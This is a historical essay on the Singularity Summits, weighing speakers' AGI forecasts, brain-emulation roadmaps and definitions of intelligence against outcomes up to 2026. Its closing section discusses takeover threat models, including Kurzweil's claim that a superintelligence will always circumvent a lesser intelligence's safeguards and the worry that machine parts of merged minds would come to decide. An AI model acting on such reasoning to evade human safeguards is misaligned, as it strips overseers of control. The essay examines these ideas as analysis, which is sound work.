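Kurzweil's own examples involve methods that already existed and needed more speed. Biochemists knew how to read DNA when the genome project began, but needed to do it faster and more cheaply. *Review of Kurzweil, 'The Singularity is Near'* quotes the book's chess example, in which Garry Kasparov scorned computer chess in 1992 and lost to a computer five years later. Chess programmers already had a method, searching through possible moves, that played better on a faster machine. At the time of the early summits, nobody could point to a program that would become as capable as a person if it ran a million times faster. Gordon Moore, whose law Kurzweil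 was extending, told Spectrum in 2008 that he was a sceptic.

Kurzweil expected the program to come from the study of the brain. In 2009 he told the audience that nobody was claiming that a copied brain would by itself complete the work of AI. The engineering involved in copying one would allow people to understand intelligence, and they would build on what they learned. Schulman objected in The New Atlantis (2009) that Kurzweil and his followers often repeated this claim without explaining how it would happen. It was a sound objection. A clerk can copy out a book in a language he doesn't know, letter by letter, and be no closer to reading it. (Whether a copied brain would be enough even if nobody understood it was a separate dispute.)

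Kurzweil had a better answer to people who couldn't imagine an intelligent machine. The next day he listed things computers now did that critics had once said they would never do, and called the critics' reasoning an "argument from incredulity". He added that people stop being impressed by an achievement once they understand how it works. The New Atlantis conceded both points, but complained that he was addressing easy objections and not engaging his smartest critics. The list is good evidence against anyone who says "never", but it is much less useful for predicting a date, because the next item could take five years or fifty.

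### Hofstadter's complaint and Thrun's car

Douglas Hofstadter, who studies how minds work by building computer models of them, spoke second at the 2006 summit, after Kurzweil. An attendee who wrote up the event for Science and Reason agreed with what he considered Hofstadter's best point, that the subject needed much more rigorous discussion. The attendee thought Kurzweil was possibly the most rigorous speaker apart from Sebastian Thrun, but couldn't see much science in the ideas so far.

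Hofstadter said in Spectrum two years later that he doubted the singularity would happen "in the next couple of centuries". He believed that life and intelligence were far more complex than its advocates seemed to think. He didn't rule it out, and he expected enormous consequences if it came, since people would no longer be the highest form of sentient life on the planet.

Thrun, who directed Stanford's AI laboratory, said little about the singularity in 2006. He described Stanley, the driverless car with which his team had won the previous year's DARPA Grand Challenge, a desert race that the Pentagon's research agency organised. According to the attendee, he presented Stanley as the state of the art in AI. His talk gave the audience a concrete example to compare with the forecasts, a car that could follow a rough desert course for hours but could do nothing else.

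### Brooks: gradual, but certain

Rodney Brooks, who opened the 2007 summit, used Stanley to argue that the distance a machine could drive by itself had doubled every two years, as Lamis (2007), in *[Exclusive] Rodney Brooks Keynote at Singularity Summit*, reported the same day. He showed a film of a robot cart that had taken six hours to cover 20 metres in 1978. Stanley had driven the whole race in about the same time. The arithmetic is right, since the race was about 212 kilometres long, roughly 10,600 times as far as the cart went, or a little over 13 doublings in 27 years.

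The same curve also shows how extrapolation goes wrong. After five more doublings, cars in 2015 would have covered nearly 6,800 kilometres in six hours, faster than an airliner. Long before then, engineers would have had to measure progress by something other than distance, such as how often the car makes a mistake.

Brooks's second curve was for the storage in Apple's iPod. He proposed that $400 would buy 10 gigabytes in 2003 and twice as much each year after that, so an iPod would hold the Library of Congress by 2013 and every film ever made by 2020. His formula correctly gives 160 gigabytes for 2007, but it gives about 1.3 million for 2020, when the largest iPod Apple sold held 256. Capacity nearly stopped growing soon after he spoke, probably because few people wanted to carry more music than they already could.

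Brooks's main argument, which did not depend on either curve, was that real change doesn't come one thing at a time, so the world would already be very different before an artificial general intelligence appeared. "Notice I said 'when', not 'if'," he added. *The Panasonic Professor* (goatchurch, 2007), a post on a science-fiction blog, quoted the talk at length. Brooks asked the audience to imagine what Parisians in 1783, watching the first hot-air balloon drift over the city, could have guessed about an age of flight. He complained that Hollywood takes today's world and adds one new thing to it. He sketched ways an artificial general intelligence might emerge from household robots or from successors to the cochlear implant. By then, people might have changed so much that there was no clear line between "us" and "them", and they might not notice the turning point.

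Brooks disagreed with Kurzweil less than he seemed to. Both expected machines to reach human intelligence, and both expected people to put the technology into their bodies. Brooks was rejecting the sudden break predicted by Good's theory of an intelligence explosion, and Kurzweil's forecast of smooth growth didn't depend on such a break.

They differed more about dates. Brooks quoted Arthur C. Clarke as saying that people overestimate technology in the short term and underestimate it in the long term. (Econlib's *Rodney Brooks on Artificial Intelligence* (2018) credits Roy Amara, a Californian futurist, instead.) In his Spectrum article, Brooks named four abilities that any true AGI would need: the object recognition of a two-year-old, the language of a four-year-old, the manual dexterity of a six-year-old and the social understanding of an eight-year-old. He thought providing all four might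 take 10 years or 100, and he strongly suspected that nobody would build a mind recognisably like ours before 2030. Kurzweil knew that children's abilities were hard for machines to match. Notes on his talk to AI researchers in July 2006, *Why We Can Be Confident of Turing Test Capable AI*, include Marvin Minsky's remark that we still couldn't tell a machine to tie shoelaces.

### Norvig: where is the acceleration?

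Peter Norvig of Google agreed with Brooks that the singularity would be "a period, not a point", but he also challenged the premise that progress was accelerating. He opened the second day of the 2007 summit with a forecast that had underestimated progress. In a 1986 novel, Clarke imagined people 1,500 years in the future choosing a few billion pages of human writing to save in a store that one user at a time could search in tens of seconds. Twenty years after the novel, Google held tens of billions of pages and answered tens of thousands of users in tenths of a second.

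After granting that much about computing, Norvig noted that world output had grown at a steady 1.6 percent a year for a century and that life expectancy had also risen steadily. Farber (2007), in *Google co-evolving with the Web*, reported that Norvig made the same point about American output. Steady percentage growth is exponential, so these figures are consistent with the claim that progress is exponential, but they show that the growth is slow. At 1.6 percent a year, output doubles every 44 years, and the doubling time hadn't shortened while computers were invented and the internet developed.

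Kurzweil replied that his projections were mainly about information technology, and that output figures miss how much better products have become. Bailey thought the second point was excellent and illustrated it with computer prices. An Apple II with 48 kilobytes of memory cost $2,275 in 1977, or about $7,800 in 2007 money, while a basic iMac cost $1,149 in 2007. The point about quality holds for computers and perhaps for some of the wider economy, but not for life expectancy, where the figures hide no improvement in quality. Limiting the claim to information technology also meant that Kurzweil had to explain why decades of doubling there had not visibly sped up progress elsewhere.

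Norvig had also searched Google Scholar for papers containing "AI" and the phrase "unlike previous". The rate at which authors claimed novelty had not changed since 1968, and he concluded that the field was not on the verge of a major discovery, according to *Google and Continuous Improvement* (2007). This was his weakest evidence, because researchers in every period say their work is unlike what came before, so the count measures how they write. Five years later neural networks began to transform image recognition, which he could hardly have foreseen from a search of this kind.

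He listed six things an AGI would need: a logic that handles probabilities, representations built up in layers (from pixels to lines to faces to people in a crowd), the ability to learn over both, lots of data, continuous updating, and efficiency. Layered representations and learning from lots of data became central to the AI of the following decades, but the kind of logic he put first did not.

Brooks asked Norvig afterwards whether anything unexpected had emerged from Google's enormous systems. According to Farber's report, Norvig said yes, in a way, because Google had expected only to reflect the web, but the two kept changing in response to each other. Brooks, who wondered whether an AGI might already exist on Google's servers without anyone noticing, recalled in Spectrum that Norvig's answer was no. Norvig's position has barely changed. In a much later interview, he told Info-Tech that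 he did not expect a moment when people say that AGI has arrived. He said people would have called it an incredible singularity if everyone had gone overnight from driving to the library to carrying the world's information in a pocket, but it happened slowly and they got used to it.

### Horgan: nobody has the code

John Horgan's case in 2008 rested partly on his list of stalled fields and partly on an argument about the brain, which he had set out in Spectrum that June. With a quadrillion synapses, each handling about ten signals a second, a brain performs some 10 quadrillion operations a second, and he expected supercomputers to pass that within a decade if trends continued. His estimate of the brain's speed was half of Kurzweil's, so the two hardly disagreed about hardware.

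Horgan argued that neuroscientists did not know the neural code, the rules by which patterns of electrical pulses carry perceptions, memories and thoughts. The information might lie in how often a cell fires, or in the exact timing between pulses. Wolf Singer of the Max Planck Institute for Brain Research proposed that it lies in large groups of cells firing together, and Gerald Edelman proposed that it lies in a competition between populations of cells. Singer thought that the brain probably used many codes, and Christof Koch thought that there might be no universal principle at all. Andrew Schwartz, who had taught monkeys to move robotic arms through chips in their brains, told Horgan that no one had any idea how memories are encoded. If they were right, doubling the speed of computers would not supply the missing program, and neither would copying a brain to learn from it, at least not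 soon.

On stage in San Jose, Horgan asked Kurzweil whether the neural code behind human reasoning would run on a different substrate. According to Grossman's report, Kurzweil replied that amplifying intelligence was the key to the singularity. He also said that a machine that passed the Turing test and had emotional intelligence would convince us it was conscious, though it would not prove this philosophically. His reply was candid about consciousness but did not answer Horgan's question about the neural code.

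Kurzweil's 2009 reply, that the brain's design is highly redundant, comes closer to an answer. The human genome has about three billion letters at two bits each, or roughly 750 megabytes, and the instructions for growing a brain have to fit inside it. So the basic design can't require the trillions of lines of code that Kurzweil said Horgan had in mind. But a compact design isn't necessarily easy to find, since biologists had the whole genome by 2003 and could not derive a theory of thought from it.

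Horgan was probably right about the state of neuroscience, and this weakens Kurzweil's case for reaching machine intelligence by reverse-engineering the brain. It is weaker evidence that machine intelligence is far off, because engineers may build it without deciphering the brain's code. The language models of the 2020s learned to converse and write programs while neuroscientists still disagreed about how the brain stores a memory.

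### Cowen and Vassar: had innovation stalled?

Norvig had said that progress was steady, but the economist Tyler Cowen thought it had slowed in the United States. In *The Great Stagnation*, published in early 2011, he argued that Americans had benefited for generations from easy gains, such as free land, the great inventions of the late nineteenth century and sending most children to school, and that these gains had been running out since the 1970s. At that year's summit he gave a talk on the subject and then debated it with Michael Vassar.

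MIRI's index has neither a recording nor a transcript of the debate, so one can only describe the views the two men already held. Vassar was an unlikely champion of accelerating returns. He expected a singularity to matter enormously, and had told Forbes (2009) that people living after it would be "as powerless as jellyfish". But a forum post, *Is technological change accelerating?*, reports that Yudkowsky told a summit audience he was agnostic on that question and named Vassar and Peter Thiel as sceptics. Leading figures in the institute did not rely on accelerating change, the best-known argument at their own conference.

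Their position was consistent. If Cowen was right, ordinary American incomes grew slowly between 1973 and 2011, while computing power, at one doubling every two years, increased about 500,000-fold. That would count against the view that accelerating progress in computing automatically accelerates everything else. An intelligence explosion doesn't depend on that wider acceleration, although a stagnant economy might take longer to pay for the research that leads to one.

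### Armstrong: the record of AI predictions

By 2012, speakers had spent six years predicting when machines would surpass people. That year, Stuart Armstrong, a mathematician at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, asked the audience how reliable such predictions were. His talk, which drew on work with Kaj Sotala, survives in a transcript, *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong, 2012).

He first explained why forecasts of AGI are likely to be poor. Research by the psychologist James Shanteau suggests that experts judge well when they agree with one another, when they can break a problem into parts, and above all when they get feedback on their mistakes. People who predict AGI get no feedback, because nobody has built it.

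Armstrong then distinguished "grind" from "insight". Grind is work that gets done if enough people keep at it, such as making the next Michael Bay film, and earlier films give a basis for estimating how long it will take. Nobody can estimate in this way when a mathematician will prove the Riemann hypothesis, because the proof needs an idea that no one has had yet. Armstrong said that many forecasters predict an insight while pretending to predict grind. The typical case was "Moore's law, hence AGI", the argument that AGI will arrive because computers will match the brain on some measure by a certain year. This argument leaves out the same premise that was missing from Kurzweil's.

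For evidence Armstrong used a database of AI predictions that the Singularity Institute had collected, going back to the 1950s. It contained 95 predictions of when AGI would arrive. He reduced each to a single median date, a process he called somewhat subjective, and sorted the predictors into experts and others. His findings were these:

- The dates were "all over the place". Two typical predictions easily differed by 20 years, about seven lay beyond 2100, and experts showed no sign of converging.
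- About a third of the predictions put AGI 15 to 25 years ahead of the year in which the person was writing.
- Experts and non-experts showed much the same pattern, and so did the old predictions whose dates had already passed.
- There was no real evidence that people predict AGI for just before their own deaths, an idea known as the Maes-Garreau law.

The last result counts against Grossman's suspicion that speakers chose dates they hoped to live to see. Armstrong subtracted each person's expected lifespan from his predicted date. If the suspicion were right, the differences should have bunched around zero, and they didn't.

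Predictions do cluster at 15 to 25 years away, but not overwhelmingly. If people spread their guesses evenly over the next 50 years, a fifth would fall in that ten-year window. Armstrong's explanation for the cluster was that such a date is close enough to make the work seem worth doing, but too far off for anyone to be proved wrong soon.

The comparison of experts with non-experts needs more caution, because Grace (2016), a researcher at AI Impacts, reported an error in Armstrong and Sotala's paper. Until someone redoes the comparison, it is safer not to draw conclusions from it. The finding that predicted dates vary widely still holds, since it does not depend on dividing the predictors into groups.

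Others found further reasons to distrust the forecasts. In 2016 Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, looked at Grace's chart of forecasts and judged that the median date had moved later by about one year per calendar year. It also quoted her concern that optimists are more likely to enter the field and that forecasts of an early arrival are more likely to be published. In a rough comparison in *Superintelligence Reading Group 2*, written for an online reading group, the dates given in surveys were up to 23 years later than those in public statements by similar people. Conferences probably favour early forecasts even more strongly, since few organisers invite speakers who expect nothing to happen for a century.

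In the questions afterwards, a man asked whether more uncertainty meant a later date. Armstrong said that uncertainty should widen the range in both directions, because a crucial insight might arrive tomorrow. He gave his own 80 percent range as 5 to 100 years, and the audience laughed. Another questioner asked how predictions had fared in other fields where the problem was eventually solved. Armstrong agreed that this would be a very good test, but he had no database for it. Without that comparison, his data showed that people had been bad at predicting when AGI would arrive, but not whether they were worse at this than at predicting when other inventions would.

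### The dates, and what became of them

Speakers at the summits gave at least a dozen forecasts with dates. The entries below from Brooks and Hofstadter appeared in Spectrum in 2008, not on stage, but they are useful because they predict that something will not happen.

| Forecaster | Year | Forecast | Due | Status, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben Goertzel | 2007 | "Positive singularity" in nine years, "if we really, really try" | 2016 | Failed as a date |
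| Peter Voss | 2007 | AI "almost certainly" in under ten years, "quite likely" in under five | 2012, 2017 | Failed |
| Dharmendra Modha | 2008 | Simulation of a whole human brain at full speed | 2018 | Failed |
| Itamar Arel | 2009 | AGI in perhaps ten years | 2019 | Failed |
| Ray Kurzweil | 2007 | Computing power of a brain in a $1,000 laptop | 2022 | Failed |
| Ray Kurzweil | 2006, 2007 | Turing test passed by 2029; AI before 2030 | 2029 | Open |
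| Vernor Vinge | 2008 | Singularity, barring major disasters | 2030 | Open |
| Rodney Brooks | 2008 | No humanlike AI before 2030 | 2030 | Open |
| Ray Kurzweil | 2008 | Singularity | 2045 | Open |
| Justin Rattner | 2008 | Singularity | 2050 | Open |
| James Hughes | 2007 | Self-willed machine minds "very likely" within fifty years | 2057 | Open |
| Stuart Armstrong | 2012 | AGI in 5 to 100 years, with 80 percent confidence | 2017–2112 | Open |
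| Douglas Hofstadter | 2008 | Probably no singularity for a couple of centuries | About 2200 | Open |

Voss's forecast failed most clearly, because he was so confident in it. Goertzel's is harder to judge. He kept to his date better than most. In a 2006 talk he promised ten years, and in 2009 he told the audience that seven were left, rather than restarting the count. But he always added the condition that people really try, and according to The New Atlantis, he closed the 2009 talk by asking for money and C++ programmers. No outcome can prove a forecast with that condition wrong, since its author can always say that nobody tried hard enough.

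Kurzweil's laptop forecast failed. In 2022 a $1,000 laptop managed a few trillion calculations a second, several thousand times fewer than his own estimate for the brain. By 2018 neither Modha's lab nor anyone else had simulated a human brain at full speed. Both forecasts were about hardware, which Armstrong would have called grind and which was supposed to be the predictable part of the argument.

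The open forecasts may still come true despite the five failures. Until someone builds an AGI, every prediction of one that comes due will be wrong, however good the later ones are. Short forecasts come due first, so the early results were bound to look bad. The failures do show that "almost certainly" meant very little when an AGI builder said it about his own project.

The next few years will be more informative, because the dates Kurzweil and Vinge forecast both fall within them. In one of the interviews from 2022 to 2025 collected in LifeArchitect's *Ray Kurzweil*, Kurzweil repeated that AGI would arrive by 2029. AI systems in October 2026 do many kinds of intellectual work that no machine could do when the last summit closed, so his forecast no longer sounds eccentric, but researchers do not agree that any of these systems is an AGI. Vinge stood by 2030 but had less faith in extrapolating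 from trends. He told the 2008 summit, as Wood reported, that "classic trendline analysis is seriously doomed". His 2007 talk, *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, was about the possibility that the singularity never comes.

Kurzweil expected humanlike AI before 2030 and Brooks didn't, but both may claim to have been right because they used different standards. Kurzweil's test is whether a machine can convince people that it has a mind. Brooks asked for cognition and consciousness recognisably similar to our own. A machine could pass Kurzweil's test while people still argue about whether it meets Brooks's standard.

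## Would the first human-level machine be a copy of the brain?

Speakers who agreed on when a human-level machine would arrive could still disagree about how to build it. Engineers might copy a human brain into a computer, learn how the brain thinks and build something similar, or design a mind from scratch. The choice affected how dangerous the result might be. A copied brain would start with a person's memories and affections, while a designed mind would have whatever goals its makers gave it, on purpose or by accident. Reason magazine's report on the 2009 summit described building on uploaded brains as one way to make machines that are friendly to people, and said friendliness would be much harder to guarantee otherwise.

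Copying a human brain is only partly reassuring. Anders Sandberg, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, told the 2009 audience that the first copy would have to be of a particular person. According to Fox, he added that this person's traits could spread with the software to every later machine. Fox guessed that the volunteer would be a half-stoned student who needed the money. Even a better volunteer might behave badly with enough power over everyone else.

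Salamon had raised another problem that morning, though not as an objection to Sandberg. According to one attendee's notes, she said that someone with digital access to a mind could test a change to it in minutes, keep the variants that were best at maths or at earning money, and copy those. Since nobody would be selecting for kindness, after enough rounds the result might be no more human than a machine designed from scratch. A copied brain would therefore have human values only as long as its owners took care to preserve them.

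### Sandberg's roadmap

Sandberg described whole brain emulation as engineering without understanding. Engineers wouldn't need to know what memory or intelligence is if they could measure the brain's parts and knew how each one behaves. This was its main attraction as an answer to the problem of the missing program. In the terms Armstrong used three years later, emulation required a great deal of grind instead of an insight that nobody had.

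The work would begin with a scan. Sandberg reported a rough consensus that it had to show details of 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre). A human brain, at about 1.4 litres, contains roughly a thousand billion billion blocks of that size. At one byte per block, the images would fill more than a billion one-terabyte disks. Sandberg's favourite machine, the knife-edge scanning microscope at Texas A&M University, imaged tissue as it sliced it and had already imaged a whole mouse brain. But it used light, which can't show details near 5 nanometres across. Electron microscopes could, but only in tiny samples of tissue.

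Software would then have to turn the images into a model by following each nerve fibre from slice to slice and working out what each connection did. Sandberg said graduate students could do this by hand. The harder question was how much detail the model needed. He hoped the brain would have what he called scale separation, which lets physicists predict the pressure of a gas without following its molecules, because the molecules' movements average out. If it does, an emulation can ignore everything below a certain level of detail. Sandberg was optimistic but said that scientists still had to find out.

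The last stage was to run the model. The largest simulation in the attendees' notes had 22 million neurons and 11 billion synapses, the connections between neurons. A human brain has around 100 billion neurons, about 4,500 times as many. Closing that gap would take 12 doublings of computing power, or 18 years at one doubling every 18 months. With Horgan's figure of a quadrillion synapses, the gap is about 90,000-fold and would take 25 years to close. Sandberg's estimate that emulating a human brain was 20 years away is therefore reasonable for computing power. But it also requires the simulated neurons to be detailed enough and the scanning and modelling to be ready at the same time, and neither scanning nor modelling had a comparable trend.

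Khan enjoyed the talk but found the field more dependent on brute force than he had imagined. Schulman, who was setting up his computer during the talk, wrote in The New Atlantis that it was "mostly like a hodgepodge and not really a roadmap." Sandberg did not know whether a perfect emulation would have a mind, and said he would not be the first volunteer.

He also seems to have been less certain than Fox suggested that the first AI would copy a brain. Fox reported him as saying that engineers would have to start from the human brain because it is the only example of natural intelligence. But Reason quoted him as saying that we would end up with uploaded humans "if artificial intelligence does not get here first". On that reading, emulation would eventually produce a human-level machine, but another approach may well do so sooner.

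### Would the upload be you?

Randal Koene, a neuroengineer at the Fatronik-Tecnalia Foundation in Spain, spoke next and argued that people should start working on uploading immediately. He said that even if we lived longer, we would still depend on changeable environments and scarce resources, have limited intellects, and be exposed to accidents and disease. His "inescapable conclusion", as Reason reported it, was that we must free the mind from its single fragile substrate. The conclusion is not inescapable, because although spare copies would protect a person against accidents, an upload would still depend on scarce resources, including electricity, hardware and somebody to maintain both. Khan was not convinced either, and thought that piecemeal improvements to human thinking might deserve more attention than uploading.

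Another difficulty with Koene's plan was that slicing up a brain kills its owner. Chalmers argued later that day that personal identity would survive if the upload had the same functional organisation as the original, meaning that its parts affected one another in the same way. But suppose a gentler scanner left the original unharmed. There would then be two people with the same organisation, and since one could go to Paris while the other stayed at home, they couldn't both be the person who was scanned. Identical organisation may therefore be enough to produce a mind exactly like the original's, but not enough to preserve the person's identity.

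Koene and Chalmers both suggested gradual uploading as a way around this. Surgeons, or tiny machines, would replace perhaps 1 percent of the brain at a time with artificial parts that do the same job. No single replacement seems to kill the patient, so the patient apparently survives all hundred. The argument is persuasive but not decisive, because small steps can add up to a large change. Kurzweil found gradual replacement natural, since the brain replaces its own material all the time, and he expected people to upload gradually as more of their thinking moved into artificial parts. Khan thought consciousness and continuity were illusions, and that nobody should worry much about them.

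Chalmers also discussed the possibility that a superintelligent machine could collect everything a dead person had left behind, including articles, videos, blog posts and restaurant receipts, and rebuild the person from them. "Is it me?" he asked, and answered that it might be. An optimist could regard being rebuilt as waking from a long nap.

These puzzles matter a great deal to people who hope to live forever. They matter much less to people worried about dangerous machines, because a copy can share your values even if it isn't you.

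### Copying the brain or learning from it

Kurzweil wanted to copy the brain to learn its principles, while Sandberg wanted an emulation that would work even if nobody learned anything from it. Schulman objected that copying something at a low level need not reveal its higher-level structure, which is a problem for Kurzweil's plan but not for Sandberg's. Kurzweil could have answered that a running emulation is much easier to study than a living brain, because a scientist could stop it, record every neuron, remove a part and run it again. That would improve the chances of understanding the brain, though it wouldn't guarantee it.

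If Kurzweil's plan succeeded, it would lose the safety advantage of emulation. An engineer who has learned how the brain thinks can build a machine that thinks the same way but has entirely different goals, and that machine would not inherit any person's conscience.

In August 2010 the organisers held a separate debate on copying the brain, after eight hours of lectures, according to an eyewitness report on SmartData Collective. Dennis Bray spent half an hour on the workings of a single cell and what biologists still didn't know about it. He said the brain has 100 billion neurons with poorly understood connections, and asked how anybody could model a machine on it. Terry Sejnowski, who ran a computational biology laboratory at the Salk Institute in California, showed a simulation of a neuron releasing a chemical signal, set to the music from *2001: A Space Odyssey*. He agreed that the complexity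 was daunting, but said that computers were improving exponentially and that even an incomplete model would show scientists which missing pieces to look for.

Sejnowski described how science often works, but he gave no reason to expect the last missing piece soon. The eyewitness left thinking that scientists would always find more complexity underneath. He also doubted whether the brain was the right model, since early aviators had studied birds but the machines that succeeded were not very birdlike.

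Bray (2011) put his case in more detail seven months later in *Brain vs. Machine*. He wrote that a synapse contains many hundreds of kinds of protein, and that representing a synapse with a single line of code seemed fatuous. Such a model would leave out the growth and shrinkage of synapses during learning, as well as hormones, oxygen and blood flow. He argued that a simulated network of any size would be "just another electric doll" without something equivalent to a brain's years of development.

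*Brains Simpler Than Brain Cells?*, a post on Robin Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, answers this kind of argument. Much of a cell's complexity lets it reproduce and defend itself. An emulation needs only what the cell does for the brain, which is to take in signals, change its internal state and send signals out. It could therefore leave out some items on Bray's list, probably including most of the proteins, but not the growth of synapses, which is part of how the internal state changes when a brain learns. The roundworm *C. elegans* supports Bray on this point. It has only 302 neurons, and biologists had published its complete wiring diagram, the one Koene recommended to his audience, in 1986. Yet by 2010 nobody had turned the diagram into a program that reproduced the worm's behaviour.

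Bray and Sejnowski were closer on machine intelligence than their debate suggests, since neither expected a future that depended on copying the brain. Bray, the sceptic, wrote that machines could match human performance in any specified intellectual task within a decade, with awareness as the outstanding exception. That April, in the Scientific American article *When Will We Be Able to Build Brains Like Ours?*, Sejnowski (2010) wrote that it might not be necessary to build a cat or human brain, since "we already have fully functional cats and humans". He wrote that understanding the brain should instead let engineers build devices such as cars that share knowledge about the road.

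### Hassabis looks for the brain's software

Demis Hassabis, a former game designer with a doctorate in neuroscience, spoke at the same summit about combining neuroscience with machine learning. He was about to found the AI company DeepMind. *DeepMind and Google* (Hodson, 2019) describes his objections to two other approaches. Researchers in symbolic AI had tried to write down all the rules of human thought, but Hassabis believed the brain's workings were too subtle for that. Others were trying to reproduce the brain's physical networks, which he compared to mapping every star in the universe. He also thought they were studying the wrong level, like someone trying to understand Microsoft Excel by taking a computer apart and watching its transistors.

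Hassabis proposed a middle course, in which researchers would find the general methods the brain uses to process information and then write programs that apply them. Brain imaging had started to make this feasible. As an example, he said that the brain replays experiences during sleep and extracts general principles from them, and that a program could do the same.

He had been more specific two days earlier in an interview, The Kurzweil Library's *A new blueprint for artificial general intelligence* (2010). He said machine learning had no good way to get from perceptions to abstract knowledge, such as what a city is, and he wanted to discover how the brain did it. A silicon version, in his view, need not work in the same physical way. He said "we are at least 50 years away" from AGI by emulation, compared with Sandberg's estimate of 20 years.

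The Excel comparison repeats Schulman's objection to Kurzweil, but Hassabis used it to recommend a different way of studying the brain. A weakness of his approach was that it relied on neuroscientists being right about the brain's methods. Hodson notes that in 2018 Australian researchers questioned the findings of Hassabis's doctorate. Engineers can tolerate some of this uncertainty, because if a program learns faster by replaying its experiences, replay is useful whether or not sleeping brains do the same. DeepMind's game-playing programs did learn this way.

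### What would count as general intelligence?

Shane Legg, a computer scientist from New Zealand who would found DeepMind with Hassabis, spoke about measuring intelligence without reference to the brain. With Marcus Hutter, another summit speaker, he had defined it as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. The formula adds up how much reward an agent earns in every computable environment, and gives simpler environments more weight:

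intelligence = the sum, over all environments, of 2⁻ᴷ × expected reward

*K* is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe counts 32 times as much as one that takes 15. This weighting is a version of Occam's razor, the preference for simpler explanations.

Nobody can calculate the full sum, so Legg had built an approximate test. *quantifying artificial intelligence* (2010), a post by a blogger who found this the summit's most interesting talk, reports that the test ran AI programs automatically through more than 1,000 environments. Legg had tried it on a simplified version of AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent, which considers every computable pattern that fits what it has observed. The blogger noticed that Legg did not say exactly which environments were possible, which Legg said would take a 50-page paper. The omission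 matters because a program could score well on one collection of environments and badly on another. The formula also does not take into account what the rewards are for, so a machine could be extremely intelligent by Legg's definition and share no goals with people.

Legg then joined John Tooby, Goertzel and Yudkowsky for a panel called "Narrow and General Intelligence". MIRI lists an audio recording but no transcript, so their positions here are taken from what they said elsewhere. Tooby, a founder of evolutionary psychology, doubted the usual goal of building a generally intelligent machine. He wrote in *The Great Pivot* (2009) that computer scientists had felt on the verge of it for seventy years, while the goal kept retreating like the horizon. His field explains the mind as a collection of specialised mechanisms, each evolved to solve a particular problem. If that is how human intelligence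 works, engineers who want to imitate it have many mechanisms to discover. Legg's definition leaves open the possibility that one general learning method could be enough.

Goertzel had told the 2009 summit that he was combining all the routes. Yudkowsky had the strictest requirement, because Friendly AI needs designers who know what goals they have built in and can keep them stable. A program that imitated the brain without anyone understanding it would not meet that requirement, even if it scored well on Legg's test.

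### Mitchell and the barrier of meaning

At the last summit, in 2012, Melanie Mitchell asked what machines still lacked. Mitchell, a computer scientist at Portland State University, had studied under Hofstadter and shared his interest in analogy. She titled her talk "AI and the Barrier of Meaning", borrowing a phrase from the mathematician Gian-Carlo Rota, who had wondered in 1986 whether AI would ever crash through that barrier. *On Crashing the Barrier of Meaning in AI* (Mitchell, 2020) later explained the phrase as the belief that people actually understand the situations they meet, while even the most advanced AI systems lack a humanlike grasp of the concepts involved.

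Grossman (2012), in *Finding the gorilla*, reported that Mitchell considered analogies the key to human intelligence. Her examples included John von Neumann comparing the brain to a computer and Darwin comparing evolution to economic competition. She also showed a clip of Watson, the IBM program that had won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, asking for the category "Chicks dig me". Unlike the audience, Watson could not see why this was funny.

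Grossman replied that a productive analogy can still be wrong. A computer keeps data exactly as it was, but psychologists such as Elizabeth Loftus have shown that people embellish, change and lose their memories. This is a fair objection to thinking of the brain as a computer that stores files, but it doesn't refute emulation, since an accurate copy of a brain would change and lose its memories too.

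Norvig's talk at the same summit was a stronger challenge to Mitchell. Google had built its translation service by matching documents that existed in several languages and calculating which phrases probably corresponded. The results were patchy, but people used them, and nobody had taught the program what a sentence meant. Google's researchers had also built a system that learned to recognise cats. It didn't necessarily use the patterns a person would pick out, and Grossman saw no reason why it should. Mitchell could accept all this and still say that the programs didn't understand anything, but Norvig's examples cast doubt on whether they had to understand in order to be useful.

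### Which route was ahead by 2026

The strongest AI systems of October 2026 are large neural networks that learn from huge amounts of text, code and images, and then from trial and error. In June 2026 Hassabis told an audience at the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) that people would look back and realise they had been "standing in the foothills of the singularity". He was right that nobody would need to copy the brain's wiring to get this far. But the networks resemble the brain only loosely, and language models draw at least as much on the statistical approach that Norvig described as on discoveries about how people think.

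Emulation is far behind. Nobody has emulated a human brain, and Sandberg's twenty years end in 2029. In 2024 an international team published the wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 139,000 neurons. A human brain has more than 600,000 times as many neurons, and a wiring diagram still leaves out much of what an emulation needs.

The machines that came first are language models, which learn from the writing of millions of people. They are neither copied people nor minds designed from nothing. The closest idea at the summits was perhaps Chalmers's idea of reconstructing a dead person from blog posts and receipts, though a language model doesn't reproduce any one person. It learns a great deal about what people value, but that doesn't guarantee it will share those values.

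## Would a superintelligence be benign by default?

Speakers at the summits disagreed about whether a superintelligence would treat people well if nobody designed its goals with special care. Some expected greater intelligence to bring greater wisdom, or expected people and machines to merge. Others argued that a machine pursuing almost any goal would endanger people if it were intelligent enough.

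### "Because it will be us"

Kurzweil didn't think engineers could contain a superintelligence. He wrote in *The Singularity Is Near*, in a passage that Hibbard quoted before the first summit, that greater intelligence "will always find a way to circumvent" the safeguards of a lesser one. He was still optimistic because he expected AI to be "intimately embedded in our bodies and brains", and so to "reflect our values because it will be us".

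On this view, the same person decides how to use the extra ability after each addition of machine intelligence, and still loves the same family. By the time most thinking happens in the machine parts, there is no separate machine whose goals could conflict with ours. Kurzweil also thought people would have little choice about merging with machines. In *A Conversation with Ray Kurzweil* (Cavalier and Leahy, 2009), he defined the Singularity as a time of change so fast that nobody will be able to follow it "unless you merge with the intelligent technology we are creating".

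The argument is attractive because nobody has to work out how to write human values into a program. The person brings them along.

Hibbard was not reassured, because the values of some humans "have led to much misery for other humans". If a few people became far more intelligent than everyone else and kept their competitive instincts, they could create a society that the vast majority would not want. Merging would then protect the people who merged first but perhaps nobody else.

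Timing is a bigger problem, because a company can run an AGI on its own servers without persuading anyone to accept an implant, and Voss and Goertzel were trying to build one. The speed of machine thought makes the problem worse. According to Bailey, Yudkowsky told the 2007 audience that a mind working a million times faster than ours would do a year's thinking in 31 seconds. If a merged person's biological brain had to approve every decision, the machine part would spend most of its time waiting, so rivals who let the machine part decide would have a large advantage. The more people did the same to keep up, the more the outcome would depend on the machine part's goals, which is the problem merging was supposed to remove.

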